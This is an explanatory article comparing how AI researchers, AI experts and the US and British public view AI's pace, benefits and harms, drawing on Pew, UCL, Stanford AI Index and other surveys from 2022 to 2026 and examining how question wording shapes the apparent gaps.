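# How AI researchers and the general public differ in their concern about the pace of powerful AI

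## Who is compared, and what the surveys ask

Surveys have found that the American public and people who work on artificial intelligence (AI) view the technology differently. About two thirds of US adults think AI is moving too fast. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported a share of 63% on 17–23 February 2026, and Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reported 64% on 24–28 September. Experts seemed more hopeful when Pew surveyed them between August and October 2024. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues' *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that most expected AI to have a positive impact on the United States over the next 20 years.

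There are three common ways to read this difference. The first is that experts are hopeful and the public is worried. The second is that both groups fear the same harms but disagree about the benefits. The third, which rests mostly on evidence from 2026, is that researchers have also come to want a slower pace. Choosing among them takes some care, because the two findings above come from different groups of people, are well over a year apart, and cover different subjects. In 2024, Pew asked its experts about AI's effects but not about its speed.

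The public dispute over pace goes back to two statements from 2023. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that more than 31,000 people have signed. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not agree to this quickly. On 30 May another nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, released a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included the prominent AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind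 and Anthropic. The statement contains no request about speed, which may help explain why people leading the development of the strongest models signed it.

### Who counts as an expert

In nearly all of the relevant polls, "the public" means US adults. "Experts" is a much looser term, and people debating AI tend to use it for several groups without distinguishing them.

An AI researcher publishes or works on AI research, but survey teams differ on whom they count. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) grouped academics and industry professionals as "practitioners". Respondents chose their own group, but Loakman and Lin dropped any self-described practitioner who rated their own general or technical knowledge of AI below 3 on a five-point scale.

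Pew's "AI experts" are an even broader group. For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain and colleagues compiled a list of people who had published or presented at any of 21 AI conferences in 2023 and 2024. The conferences, all named in the report's methodology, include research meetings such as NeurIPS, one of the largest in machine learning, as well as meetings on ethics or government policy and several trade events, such as the AI in Finance Summit New York. People on the list could take part if they lived in the United States and their work or research related "in any way" to AI. A consultant who speaks about AI in banking therefore counts as much as the inventor of a new training method, so Pew's expert results only partly reflect the views of AI researchers.

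Staff of the frontier companies form another group. Frontier AI means the most capable models at a given time, and frontier companies are those that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their employees may have first-hand knowledge of unreleased systems, and many have careers and money that depend on them, but they are not all enthusiastic. Conitzer (2026) recounts in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* how Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused the two companies of gambling with people's lives.

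Safety specialists, who often work at nonprofits, study how advanced AI could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. In October 2026 Conitzer, an academic AI researcher, attended an event organised by FAR.AI, one such nonprofit. The main topic was recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs a better AI system, which then designs a better one still. Attendees generally viewed it negatively. But people who attend safety events have often chosen the subject because it worries them, so their views are a poor guide to those of the whole field.

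Conitzer recalls three fairly distinct camps at a 2017 meeting in Asilomar, California: the technology industry, academic AI researchers and futurists. The academics avoided speculation because earlier researchers had promised too much and damaged the field's reputation. He finds people harder to sort today, although academics generally remain a bit more cautious about predicting the future. A researcher who declines to speculate about catastrophe can therefore seem unworried in a survey without being especially hopeful.

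The last group, leaders, consists of heads of AI companies and public officials who speak publicly about AI. They are the voices most people hear, and they disagree about pace. At the 2026 World Economic Forum, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured slower development but doubted that an international agreement was feasible, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). President Donald Trump has rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI, wins", as Hendrix reported in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (2026).

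### Development and deployment

"AI is moving too fast" can refer to development, which means building more capable AI systems, or to deployment, which means putting AI systems into use in products, workplaces and public services. A company that trains a new model is doing development, while a hospital that starts using a model already on the market to read X-rays is deploying one. People might object to one while supporting the other or having no opinion about it. For example, a researcher might welcome the hospital's plan but want the company's training run stopped.

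The Future of Life Institute letter called for a halt to training the most powerful models, but said this was not a pause on AI development in general. It asked laboratories to use the time to make existing systems more accurate and trustworthy.

A pace question is a survey question about whether AI is moving too fast, or should move faster or slower. The wording of the main ones in 2026 suggests AI getting better more than AI spreading through offices and schools. In February, Pew asked whether AI "is advancing" too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace, with "Not sure" as a fourth answer, according to the questionnaire for Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026). YouGov (2026) also used "advancing" when it reported its poll of 29 May to 1 June. In September, AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, asked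 about AI technology in the United States "developing". Its answers were "too fast", "about right" and "too slow", according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

It is less certain that respondents hear it that way. Pew does not define "advancing" in its questionnaire, and the pace question comes after others about how often people interact with AI and what it will do to society and to them personally. Someone who has just been thinking about the chatbot at work may well answer with that chatbot in mind. It is safest to treat the pace polls as evidence of unease about AI's general progress, mixed with an unknown amount of unease about its deployment.

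Pollsters also word their questions differently, as Hendrix points out in comparing five national polls from 2026. Some asked whether AI is moving too fast, and others asked whether it should slow down. A person can believe that AI is moving too fast and still oppose a slowdown, for instance out of fear that China would pull ahead.

### Four kinds of question

Survey questions about AI fall roughly into four kinds, and how much experts and the public appear to disagree depends largely on which kind a writer cites.

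The most familiar kind of question is about a general feeling. Pew asks whether the "increased use" of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited. It put this question to both the public and the experts in 2024, and was still using the same wording with the public in June 2026 (Pew Research Center, 2026). The question is about deployment, so a respondent who likes today's tools but dreads the next generation of models has no obvious way to say so.

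Other questions name a particular harm. In 2024 Pew asked both groups how concerned they were about "AI leading to job loss", on a scale from "extremely" to "not at all". The questionnaires in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 152* (2025) list six other worries, including biased decisions, impersonation and inaccurate information. None of the seven items is loss of human control over AI, so an expert who worried mainly about that could truthfully report little concern about all of them.

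Surveys also ask researchers for probabilities, usually of existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) uses one such survey, the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, as its benchmark for how likely AI researchers think such an outcome is. These probabilities are hard to label as optimistic or pessimistic. A researcher who answers 5% thinks disaster is unlikely, which a journalist could fairly describe as optimism, but another journalist could point out that nobody would board an aircraft with a 5% chance of crashing. Pew used words instead of numbers, asking how likely AI was to "cause major harm to humans" over the next 20 years. Major harm includes many outcomes less severe than extinction.

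The remaining kind of question is about what people want done. It includes, at least loosely, questions about pace and Pew's question on whether the US government will go too far or not far enough in regulating AI. Until recently there was little evidence of this kind on researchers' views of pace. In November 2026, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* on a survey that asked researchers directly about slowing or stopping frontier AI development. This newer survey is reason enough to state that the finding that experts are hopeful dates from 2024.

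People can be hopeful about AI and still want it developed more slowly. Suppose a researcher thinks that AI has a 90% chance of turning out very well and a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, and that two more years of safety work would cut the 10% to 5%. She would sincerely say she is hopeful about AI, but she would also want a slower pace if she thought halving the risk was worth waiting two more years for the benefits. Someone who isn't thinking about catastrophe might give the same two answers because the questions cover different periods. Pew asks about AI's impact over the next 20 years but about its pace in the present, and a person may expect a good result in the 2040s while doubting that schools and courts can keep up this year.

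People are often hopeful about AI and still want to slow it down. The 2023 letter ends with the hope of a long "AI summer" in which people enjoy the benefits of existing systems. Members of the public polled in September 2026 were optimistic about scientific advances from AI but wanted to slow its development, though not stop it, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*. A company could also fear self-improving AI and develop it anyway if the technology presents a Prisoner's Dilemma, where everyone would be better off holding back but each party does better by going ahead. Conitzer writes that some people at the FAR.AI event made this comparison, though others there thought it inaccurate.

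### Measuring the difference

The concern gap is the share of the public giving a worried answer to a question minus the share of researchers giving the same answer, in percentage points. In a hypothetical example, if 60% of the public and 35% of researchers said they were very worried about AI-written propaganda, the gap would be 25 points. A negative gap means that researchers are more worried than the public. The comparison only makes sense when both groups answered the same question at about the same time. Pew's surveys therefore provide 2024 gaps for general feeling and several named harms, but not for pace. These gaps use Pew's wider group of experts in place of researchers.

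How reliable a gap between the groups is depends on how the pollsters found their respondents. Pew and AP-NORC both use panels recruited at random, so that nearly every adult has a known chance of being asked. Pew mails invitations to a random sample of home addresses, asks the adult with the next birthday in each household to join, and regularly surveys those who do. Loakman and Lin, by contrast, reached people through university mailing lists, industry contacts, social media and a survey-exchange site. This method is cheaper and can still reveal interesting contrasts, but nobody can say what population the respondents represent.

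Even a random sample can be unrepresentative if the people who answer differ from those who do not, a problem called nonresponse bias. Of the panel members Pew invited to its August 2024 survey, 91% took part, but the rate falls to 3% after counting everyone who had earlier declined to join the panel or had dropped out. Pollsters try to reduce this bias by weighting, which means counting answers more heavily when they come from groups that are underrepresented in the sample. AP-NORC's *July 2026 Methodology* (2026) describes weights based on government population data and on the 2024 presidential vote. Weighting corrects less well for traits that pollsters cannot check against such records, like a strong interest in AI.

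Representative surveys of AI experts are harder to conduct because no official list of experts exists. Pew Research Center sent its 2024 survey to 7,933 people and received 1,013 completed responses, about one in eight. Pew had no reliable figures on the whole profession to weight the responses against, so it left them unweighted and cautioned that they represent only the experts who responded.

Polls of the public have a different limitation. Asking people whether AI is advancing too quickly brings up the subject, so their answers don't show its salience, meaning how much it matters to them unprompted, compared with other issues. Many people will answer sincerely but worry more about other things, such as rent. When 64% of adults say that AI is developing too fast, some of them would change their vote over it, and others had hardly thought about it before they were asked.

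## The view that experts are hopeful and the public is worried

The most familiar account is that people who know AI well expect good things from it, while most other people fear it. The best evidence for this comes from two surveys that Pew ran in 2024 and McClain and colleagues published in April 2025. Pew asked experts and the public the same questions within the same three months, so wording and timing probably explain little of the difference in their answers.

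Experts were more positive than the public in all ten areas Pew asked about, from medicine to elections. Experts in academia were nearly as hopeful as those in industry, which makes it hard to dismiss the experts' optimism as salesmanship.

### How Pew found its respondents

The public sample was 5,410 US adults from Pew's randomly recruited panel, who answered between 12 and 18 August 2024. Interviewers surveyed 215 of them by telephone, and the rest answered online. Pew weighted the answers to match the adult population on age, sex, education, race, party and other traits.

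Finding experts took much more effort. Pew's staff listed everyone who had presented or published at the 21 conferences and removed people living outside the United States, which left 8,377 names. They found email addresses for about 95% of them. The first 600 invitations, sent in mid-August, brought in very few completed surveys, so Pew waited for the academic year to start, rewrote the invitation and tested a $25 gift card on a small group before adding it to the full survey in October. By the end of that month, 1,013 experts had taken part.

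Of these experts, 74% were men. About two thirds worked at a college or university, 21% at a private company, and four in ten were students, so the typical respondent was more like a doctoral student with a conference paper than an executive at a frontier company.

Pew did not weight the experts' answers, so a different mix of experts would have produced different results. For example, male experts were much more likely than female experts to expect AI to be good for the country (63% against 36%). If half the sample had been women, the overall figure would have been about 50% instead of 56%. That is still almost three times the public's 17%, so the gender imbalance cannot explain the gap. It is harder to know how the experts who ignored Pew's emails would have answered.

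### The results behind this reading

When Pew asked about the increased use of AI in daily life, 51% of the public said they were more concerned than excited, compared with 15% of experts. Only 11% of the public were more excited than concerned, compared with 47% of experts. In each group, 38% said they were equally concerned and excited.

The groups were at least as far apart on what AI will do over the next 20 years. In the public, 17% expected it to have a positive effect on the United States, compared with 56% of experts, and 23% thought it would be good for how people do their jobs, compared with 73% of experts. In a separate question about their own lives, 24% of the public and 76% of experts thought AI was more likely to benefit than harm them.

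Experts were also more optimistic about medical care (84% expected a positive effect, against 44% of the public), the economy (69% against 21%) and school education (61% against 24%). They were slightly more hopeful even on topics where few people in either group expected AI to help, such as the news people get (18% against 10%).

Pew also interviewed 30 of the experts at length. Some were excited about handing repetitive work to software, and one hoped AI would reduce false alarms and missed cases in breast cancer diagnosis. Someone could hold these fairly ordinary hopes without any view on whether companies should build much more powerful systems.

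Pew came closest to asking about catastrophe when it asked whether AI would "cause major harm to humans". The public was again more worried, with 35% thinking this extremely or very likely, compared with 20% of experts. Among experts, 46% thought it unlikely, compared with 18% of the public.

The public is less hopeful than experts about AI, and uncertainty explains little of the difference. A third of the public could not say whether AI would benefit or harm them personally, compared with 9% of experts. Among people who did choose, about 36% of the public and 84% of experts expected to benefit. That gap of about 48 points is only slightly smaller than the 52-point gap when unsure people are included.

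Results like these help explain why this view caught on. A summary of an interview by the podcaster Rob Wiblin described the gap as "night and day". In one of its examples, 51% of experts, but only 13% of the public, thought they would one day trust AI to make important decisions for them.

### How the gap changes with the question

Experts and the public differ less consistently in their concern about particular harms than in their general feelings about AI. The table below shows the gaps in concern found by McClain and colleagues. For the four named harms, a worried answer means "extremely" or "very" concerned.

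| Subject of the question | Public worried | Experts worried | Concern gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in daily life (more concerned than excited) | 51% | 15% | +36 |
| AI leading to job loss | 56% | 25% | +31 |
| AI leading to less connection between people | 57% | 37% | +20 |
| Bias in decisions made by AI | 55% | 55% | 0 |
| People getting inaccurate information from AI | 66% | 70% | −4 |

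A journalist could quote this study correctly and report either that the public is more than three times as worried as the experts, using only the top row, or that the two groups are equally worried, using only the bottom two.

Pew asked about three more harms. Adding up the published answers gives gaps of roughly 13 points for impersonation, 11 for the misuse of personal information and 6 for people not understanding what AI can do. Across all seven named harms, the public was more worried by an average of about 11 points, less than a third of the gap in general feeling.

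The negative gap for inaccurate information is only 4 points, which is weak evidence of a real difference. Pew gives a margin of error of 1.6 points for the public and 3.1 for the experts, which combine to about 3.5 points for the difference between them. The gaps on job loss and human connection are far too large for sampling error to explain.

The results also depend on which answers count as worried. If only "extremely concerned" counts, the gap on impersonation rises from 13 to 19 points, while the gap on job loss falls from 31 to 21. On bias, the two groups are level under the usual cut-off, but the public was 6 points more likely to choose "extremely concerned".

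Experts and the public were both pessimistic about AI's effect on elections and news, but experts were not clearly more so. On elections, 61% of experts and 50% of the public expected a negative effect over the next 20 years, while 11% of experts and 9% of the public expected a positive one. Experts could be higher on both because only 9% of them were unsure, compared with 23% of the public. Among people who gave a view, about two thirds of each group expected harm. On news, 56% of experts and 51% of the public expected harm, but among those who gave a view, the public was very slightly more pessimistic.

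### Jobs and the case of truck drivers

Of the harms named, the two groups differed most on job loss, and their forecasts for jobs also differed. Among the public, 64% thought AI would lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 39% of experts. Only 5% of the public expected more jobs, against 19% of experts. A third of the experts thought AI would not make much difference.

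Experts were more pessimistic than the public about truck-driving jobs, however. 62% of experts thought AI would reduce the number of these jobs, compared with 33% of the public. This 29-point gap is nearly as large as the 31-point gap in the opposite direction for concern about job loss, and it remains large when people who were unsure are excluded. Experts were also more pessimistic about jobs for lawyers, with 38% expecting fewer, compared with 23% of the public.

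Experts' greater faith in self-driving vehicles is the most likely explanation for the result on truck drivers. In the same surveys, 51% of experts said that AI could already drive people around better than professional drivers, compared with 19% of the public. One of the experts Pew interviewed predicted that truck drivers would "be gone in 10, 20 years probably". High expectations of AI can therefore make someone hopeful about medicine and pessimistic about truck drivers' jobs. "Hopeful" describes such a person poorly, because they differ from the public in how much they think AI can do.

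Experts were about as pessimistic as the public overall when Pew asked about jobs in ten occupations, including cashiers, teachers and software engineers. On average, about 45% of each group expected fewer jobs in a given occupation. In both groups, 73% expected fewer jobs for cashiers, and the shares were almost the same for journalists. The public was more pessimistic about doctors, teachers and musicians, while experts were more pessimistic about truck drivers and lawyers, so the differences roughly cancelled out.

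It is unclear how this fits with the 25-point gap on jobs overall. Experts may expect AI to create work in occupations not on Pew's list, which would fit with their being more likely to predict a rise in total jobs. The ten occupations also do not represent the whole labour market, and Pew asked each person about only five of them. Still, the public was more pessimistic than experts about only five of the ten, while someone who knew only the overall forecasts would probably have expected this of most occupations.

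Expecting fewer jobs is also different from being concerned about job loss. While 39% of experts expected fewer jobs, only 25% were highly concerned about losing them to AI. Some experts may think the losses will be gradual, or that people will be glad to be rid of the work. One expert interviewed, a software engineer, looked forward to more automation of coding despite calling it "competition with my job".

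### Agreement on regulation and control

The two groups gave very similar answers when Pew asked whether they were more concerned that the US government would go too far in regulating the use of AI or not far enough. Among the public, 58% said "not far enough," as did 56% of experts. Experts were a little more likely to fear that the government would go too far (28% against 21%), and the public was a little more likely to be unsure.

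Most of the public (62%) and most experts (53%) had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. For companies developing and using AI responsibly, the figures were 59% and 55%. An expert who expects AI to do a lot of good is hardly complacent if they also doubt that companies or the government will handle it well.

Among the experts, 56% expected AI to be good for the country and 56% feared too little regulation, so at least 12% must have held both views. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 31% would have held both. It is therefore risky to infer from experts' optimism that they want governments to leave AI unregulated.

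Most of the public (55%) and most experts (57%) also wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives. This agreement is weaker than it looks, because 38% of experts were comfortable with the control they had, twice the share of the public. The shares wanting more control were similar partly because 26% of the public was unsure, compared with 4% of experts.

None of this shows agreement about pace. Pew's regulation question was about the use of AI, which is closer to deployment than to development. A researcher who wanted strict rules for AI in hiring could have answered "not far enough" and still wanted companies to build more capable models as quickly as possible.

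### Stanford's AI Index and the claim of a growing divide

Pew's surveys reached a new audience in April 2026 through the AI Index, an annual compilation of data on AI from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). A highlight of its chapter on surveys, *Public Opinion* (2026), says that experts and the US public "disagree on nearly everything" except elections and personal relationships, which both groups expect AI to harm. This is based on Pew's 2024 figures, including the 50-point gap on AI's effect on how people do their jobs.

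"Nearly everything" is too strong. The chapter compares the groups using Pew's questions about positive effects and jobs, which produced many of the widest gaps. It leaves out the seven named harms and the experts' views on regulation, where the groups were often close. The chapter also describes the public as "generally more likely" to expect job losses in particular occupations, but the ten averages are about equal.

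The chapter also covers newer surveys, including one from Elon University on how AI would affect human abilities by 2035. In its July 2025 poll of 1,005 US adults, 48% expected AI to do more harm than good to people's decision-making and problem-solving, compared with 30% of the experts Elon consulted. This supports the view that the public is more pessimistic than experts, on a subject Pew had not covered in 2024.

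The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, asked experts and the public to predict how AI would develop. Experts generally expected faster progress. Their median forecast was that generative AI would assist with 18% of US work hours by 2030, while the public's was 10%. (A highlight in the chapter gives the experts' figure as 80%, a misprint that Stanford HAI corrected in the web version.) These forecasts show that members of the public can believe AI is moving too fast while expecting less of it than experts do, although the forecasts don't measure worry.

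The gap between experts and the public is also partly specific to the United States. In an Ipsos survey of 30 countries included in the chapter, the share of people who thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, and 52% said these products made them nervous. Pew surveyed experts only in the United States, so its results don't show how experts elsewhere compare with the public in their own countries.

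Much of the press coverage went further than HAI and described a growing divide. The Next Web's *Stanford's annual AI report finds a widening gap* (2026) reported a "deepening disconnect" between expert optimism and public anxiety. According to a TechCrunch article quoted in Slashdot's *Stanford Report Highlights Growing Disconnect Between AI Insiders and Everyone Else*, expert and public opinions were "increasingly diverging".

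The chapter and the list of main findings in Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) both describe the gap between experts and the public as wide, but neither says that it has widened. Stanford HAI's launch announcement, *Introducing the 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), does use the phrase "widening gap", but to refer to AI advancing faster than people's ability to measure and manage it. Some journalists may have confused the two gaps.

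To show that the divide had grown, HAI would have needed at least two surveys of each group using the same questions. Pew has asked the public some of these questions repeatedly but has asked the experts only once, in 2024. These data can therefore show only whether the public's views have changed.

The public's general feeling about AI has barely changed since 2023. The share of US adults who were more concerned than excited was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, then jumped to 52% in 2023. It was 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% on 22–28 June 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). If experts' views had stayed as they were in 2024, the gap between experts and the public would have grown from 36 points to 37. Nearly all of the growth in public concern came before Pew surveyed any experts.

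This average stayed flat, but opinion shifted within age groups. Between 2024 and 2026, the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 39% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 56% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. A report of rising anger among young people can therefore be accurate even if the public as a whole has not become more worried.

The evidence for a growing gap is better on jobs. The share of the public expecting AI to lead to fewer jobs rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in June 2026, when asked the same question. In February 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 67% of adults had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. The share with little or no confidence in companies stayed at 59%.

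Expectations of AI's overall effect are harder to compare because Pew changed its question from AI's impact on "the U.S." in 2024 to its impact on "society" in the February survey. The share expecting a positive effect over 20 years went from 17% to 16%, while the share expecting a negative one rose from 35% to 40%. The new wording could account for some or all of that rise.

Even the result on jobs shows a growing divide only if experts' views have not shifted in the same direction as the public's. The gap would still be 25 points if the share of experts expecting fewer jobs had risen from 39% to 46%. Such a rise is plausible, because AI systems became much better over those two years at the kinds of work experts do themselves.

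## The view that both groups fear the same harms and differ over benefits

In 2024, the experts Pew surveyed and the US public differed far more in their general feelings about AI than in their concern about particular harms. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London (UCL) found something similar in a larger survey that summer. To explain the gap, they argue in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that researchers and the public largely agree on what could go wrong with AI and differ mainly over how much good it will do.

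Slowing AI down delays its benefits, which is a small loss to someone who expects few. Two people with the same fears could therefore disagree about how fast AI should advance because only one expects it to cure diseases.

### How the UCL team surveyed researchers

O'Donovan and colleagues built a list of AI researchers from arXiv, a website where scientists post papers, often before a journal has reviewed them. They collected 43,325 papers on AI, machine learning, computer vision and language processing, posted between January 2020 and February 2024. These papers had about 165,000 authors, and the team emailed a random sample of nearly 100,000. The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024, and the team analysed 4,260 responses.

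An "AI researcher" in this survey is anyone who co-wrote one of those papers, including engineers who apply machine learning in other fields and social scientists who study AI. Three quarters said their job mostly involved AI. Most (77%) worked at universities or research organisations, 71% had a PhD and 81% were men. They worked in 92 countries, with a quarter in the United States, 11% in the UK and 8% in China.

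The team took the public's views from British surveys from 2023 and copied some of their questions. The main survey, by the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS, 2023), polled adults in Great Britain between 26 July and 1 October 2023.

Comparing researchers worldwide with British adults is not ideal, but the team found no substantial differences between UK-based researchers and the rest. The year between the surveys also probably matters little, since the share of British adults who thought AI had more risks than benefits was 26% in November 2023 and 25% in August 2024 (ONS, 2026).

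### Benefits and harms side by side

According to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025), 54% of the researchers thought AI had more benefits than risks, 33% thought the two were about equal and 9% saw more risks. Among the British public in 2023, 14% saw more benefits, 43% thought the two were about equal, 28% saw more risks and 16% did not know. The gap between the groups was 40 points for those who saw more benefits, compared with 19 points for those who saw more risks.

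Someone may think the risks of AI outweigh the benefits because they see large risks or because they see few benefits, so a question about the balance cannot show where the disagreement lies. The UCL team and ONS also gave people lists of possible good and bad effects and let them choose as many as they liked. The table below combines the ONS results with the researchers' answers that Tech Brew reported.

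| Possible effect of AI | Public, 2023 | Researchers, 2024 | Public minus researchers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better access to education | 25% | 75% | −50 |
| Easier jobs (public figure: people in work) | 28% | 72% | −44 |
| Better access to healthcare | 31% | 57% | −26 |
| Personal data used without consent | 72% | 65% | +7 |
| More cybercrime | 60% | 59% | +1 |
| Fake news and misinformation | 68% | 77% | −9 |

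Both groups chose the same three harms most often, though in a different order. The gaps between the groups on these harms were small, while the gaps on benefits were several times larger. The groups' worries differed further down the list, where the public's fourth was worse customer service and the researchers' was less social interaction.

O'Donovan and colleagues also report that fewer than 1% of researchers thought AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public. This comparison exaggerates the difference. The UCL team asked about "people's lives", but ONS asked about "your life", and someone who has no use for AI may still expect it to help others. The share seeing no benefit to their own life was 57% among people aged 70 and over, and some respondents explained that they were retired or did not use computers. Among people with a degree, who are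 more comparable to researchers, the share was 20%, which is closer to the researchers' figure but still far above it.

The same difference in wording may hide some disagreement about harms. People have reason to choose fewer harms when asked about their own lives than when asked about everyone's, yet the British public chose the three main harms about as often as the researchers did. If ONS had asked about "people's lives", the public might have seemed more worried than the researchers, and more hopeful than it seemed in the actual survey.

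Choosing a harm from a list also doesn't show how strongly someone fears it. A researcher who finds fake news a nuisance and a voter who thinks it will destroy democracy would tick the same box. The lists are therefore good evidence that the two groups recognise the same harms, but weaker evidence that they fear them equally.

Other questions gave mixed results. Among academic researchers, 47% said AI companies should need creators' explicit permission to train models on their work, as did 43% of industry researchers and 37% of the British public in a 2023 poll. But a quarter of the public did not know, and among people with an opinion, about half of both academics and the public supported the requirement. Researchers cared less than the public about AI systems being able to explain their decisions. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), the full report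 on the survey, also reports that the two groups disagreed about who should be responsible for the safe use of AI.

The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Comparing general public views with expert opinions* also found overlap, with privacy the top area of concern about AI's expected effects by 2040 for both US adults and experts. Its expert sample was not scientific, so this is only modest support.

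The British public has since become more pessimistic about AI. In June 2026, ONS found that 38% of adults saw more risks than benefits, up 13 points from August 2024. Since 2023, the share concerned about fake news had risen from 68% to 81%, while the share expecting better access to healthcare had fallen from 31% to 20%. ONS changed its definition of AI slightly over this period, which may have affected the answers. Estimates also vary by pollster. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) reported that 52% saw more risks than benefits in a poll conducted the same month. Even so, the gap between researchers and the public, which was mainly over benefits in 2024, may now owe more to the public's fear of harm.

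### The one thing that most worries researchers

The UCL team also asked researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and received 3,718 answers in their own words. Software for sorting the answers by topic proved unhelpful, so one researcher read a tenth of them and drew up 65 categories. The team refined these to 51 and then assigned each answer up to three.

The researchers named a wide range of worries, most often malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). For 5.1%, the main worry was exaggerated claims for AI, and 1% feared that progress would stall. Only 3.4% named existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues describe this as a corrective to the field of AI safety, which they think focuses too much on speculative, long-term dangers.

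The 3.4% for existential risk depends partly on how the team drew its categories. The team separately counted "alignment and control", meaning whether AI systems act on human values and stay under human control (4.0% of answers), "advanced AI" (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Together with existential risk, these add up to 12%, more than any single category, although the true share is lower if some answers fell into more than one. Some of these answers were not clearly fears, such as one under "advanced AI" that was simply "I think the most interesting one is AGI."

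Karanam, who did most of the coding, also writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story" because a larger group worried about controlling or aligning future AI.

Combining categories also supports the opposing view. Nearly a quarter of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use, at least twice as many as mentioned any of the worries about advanced AI. But as Karanam notes, few of these researchers described the misuse they had in mind. "Malicious use" could mean anything from a scam email to a biological weapon, so some of these answers may also have been about catastrophe.

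A more basic problem is that people can name one top worry without thinking other risks are small. If every researcher thought AI was certain to spread misinformation and had a 5% chance of causing human extinction, they might all name misinformation, and the survey would record no concern about extinction.

The open question in the UCL survey asked for researchers' main worry, so it missed other concerns they held. Only 4.0% of answers named privacy, but 65% of researchers chose the use of personal data without consent when they saw it on a list. For misinformation, the figures were 8.8% and 77%. The low figure for existential risk therefore doesn't show that researchers think it is unimportant.

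Researchers have given different answers when asked about catastrophe directly. IFLScience's *A Third of AI Researchers Think AI Could Cause Catastrophic Outcomes* reported on an older survey in which about a third believed that AI could cause a catastrophe on the scale of all-out nuclear war. Someone who thinks such a disaster is possible may still think it very unlikely. But the gap between a third and 3.4% shows that the results depend heavily on which question is asked.

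O'Donovan and colleagues deliberately did not ask for probabilities because, they argue, such questions treat researchers as forecasters and hide how uncertain and varied their views are. The objection is reasonable, but as a result their survey does not measure how large researchers think the risk of catastrophe is. It shows what comes to mind first, which helps indicate what researchers might want to discuss with the public.

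The concerns that come to mind also depend on what people expect AI to become. Some researchers thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks, was inevitable. They were more likely to worry about existential risk and alignment than those who did not (5% against 1%), and much less likely to worry about hype (2% against 10%). Tech Brew also points out that the survey took place before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Progress in these models could have changed what researchers expect.

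### Scientists who see both high risks and high benefits

Better evidence for this view comes from a study in which both groups rated risks and benefits separately, on the same scale. For the dissertation *Scientists’ Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Bao contacted US-based scientists who had published on AI between 2010 and 2020. Of these, 2,352 responded in March and April 2022. They came from many disciplines, and fewer than half worked in computer and information science. Bao compared them with a nationally representative sample of US adults from 2020, which Bao, Krause and colleagues had already analysed in *Whose AI?*

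Respondents rated how likely AI was to have each of ten effects, from 1 ("not at all likely") to 7 ("certain"). The scientists and the public both gave an average rating of 4.6 to the five harms, which included worsening inequality, threatening personal liberties and displacing workers. For the five benefits, which included a stronger economy and better health, the scientists averaged 4.8 and the public 3.9. This is almost exactly the pattern O'Donovan and colleagues describe.

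Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025) later published an analysis that sorted people into types by their pattern of answers. The table gives their results as quoted by O'Donovan and colleagues.

| Type | Risks | Benefits | AI scientists | US public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent | High | High | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Positive | Low | High | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical | High | Low | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Ambiguous | Medium | Medium | 28.8% | 45.9% |
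| Indifferent | Low | Low | 0.2% | 3.1% |

About 50% of scientists and 47% of the public saw high risks (first and third rows combined). About 62% of scientists and 26% of the public saw high benefits (first two rows combined). The most common type of scientist expected a lot of both good and harm.

The group sizes are less reliable than they look. In the dissertation, which used largely the same data, Bao put 21% of scientists in the sceptical group and 9% in the ambiguous one, roughly the reverse of the published figures. The ambivalent group was 41% in both. The average ratings are more reliable because they do not depend on this sorting.

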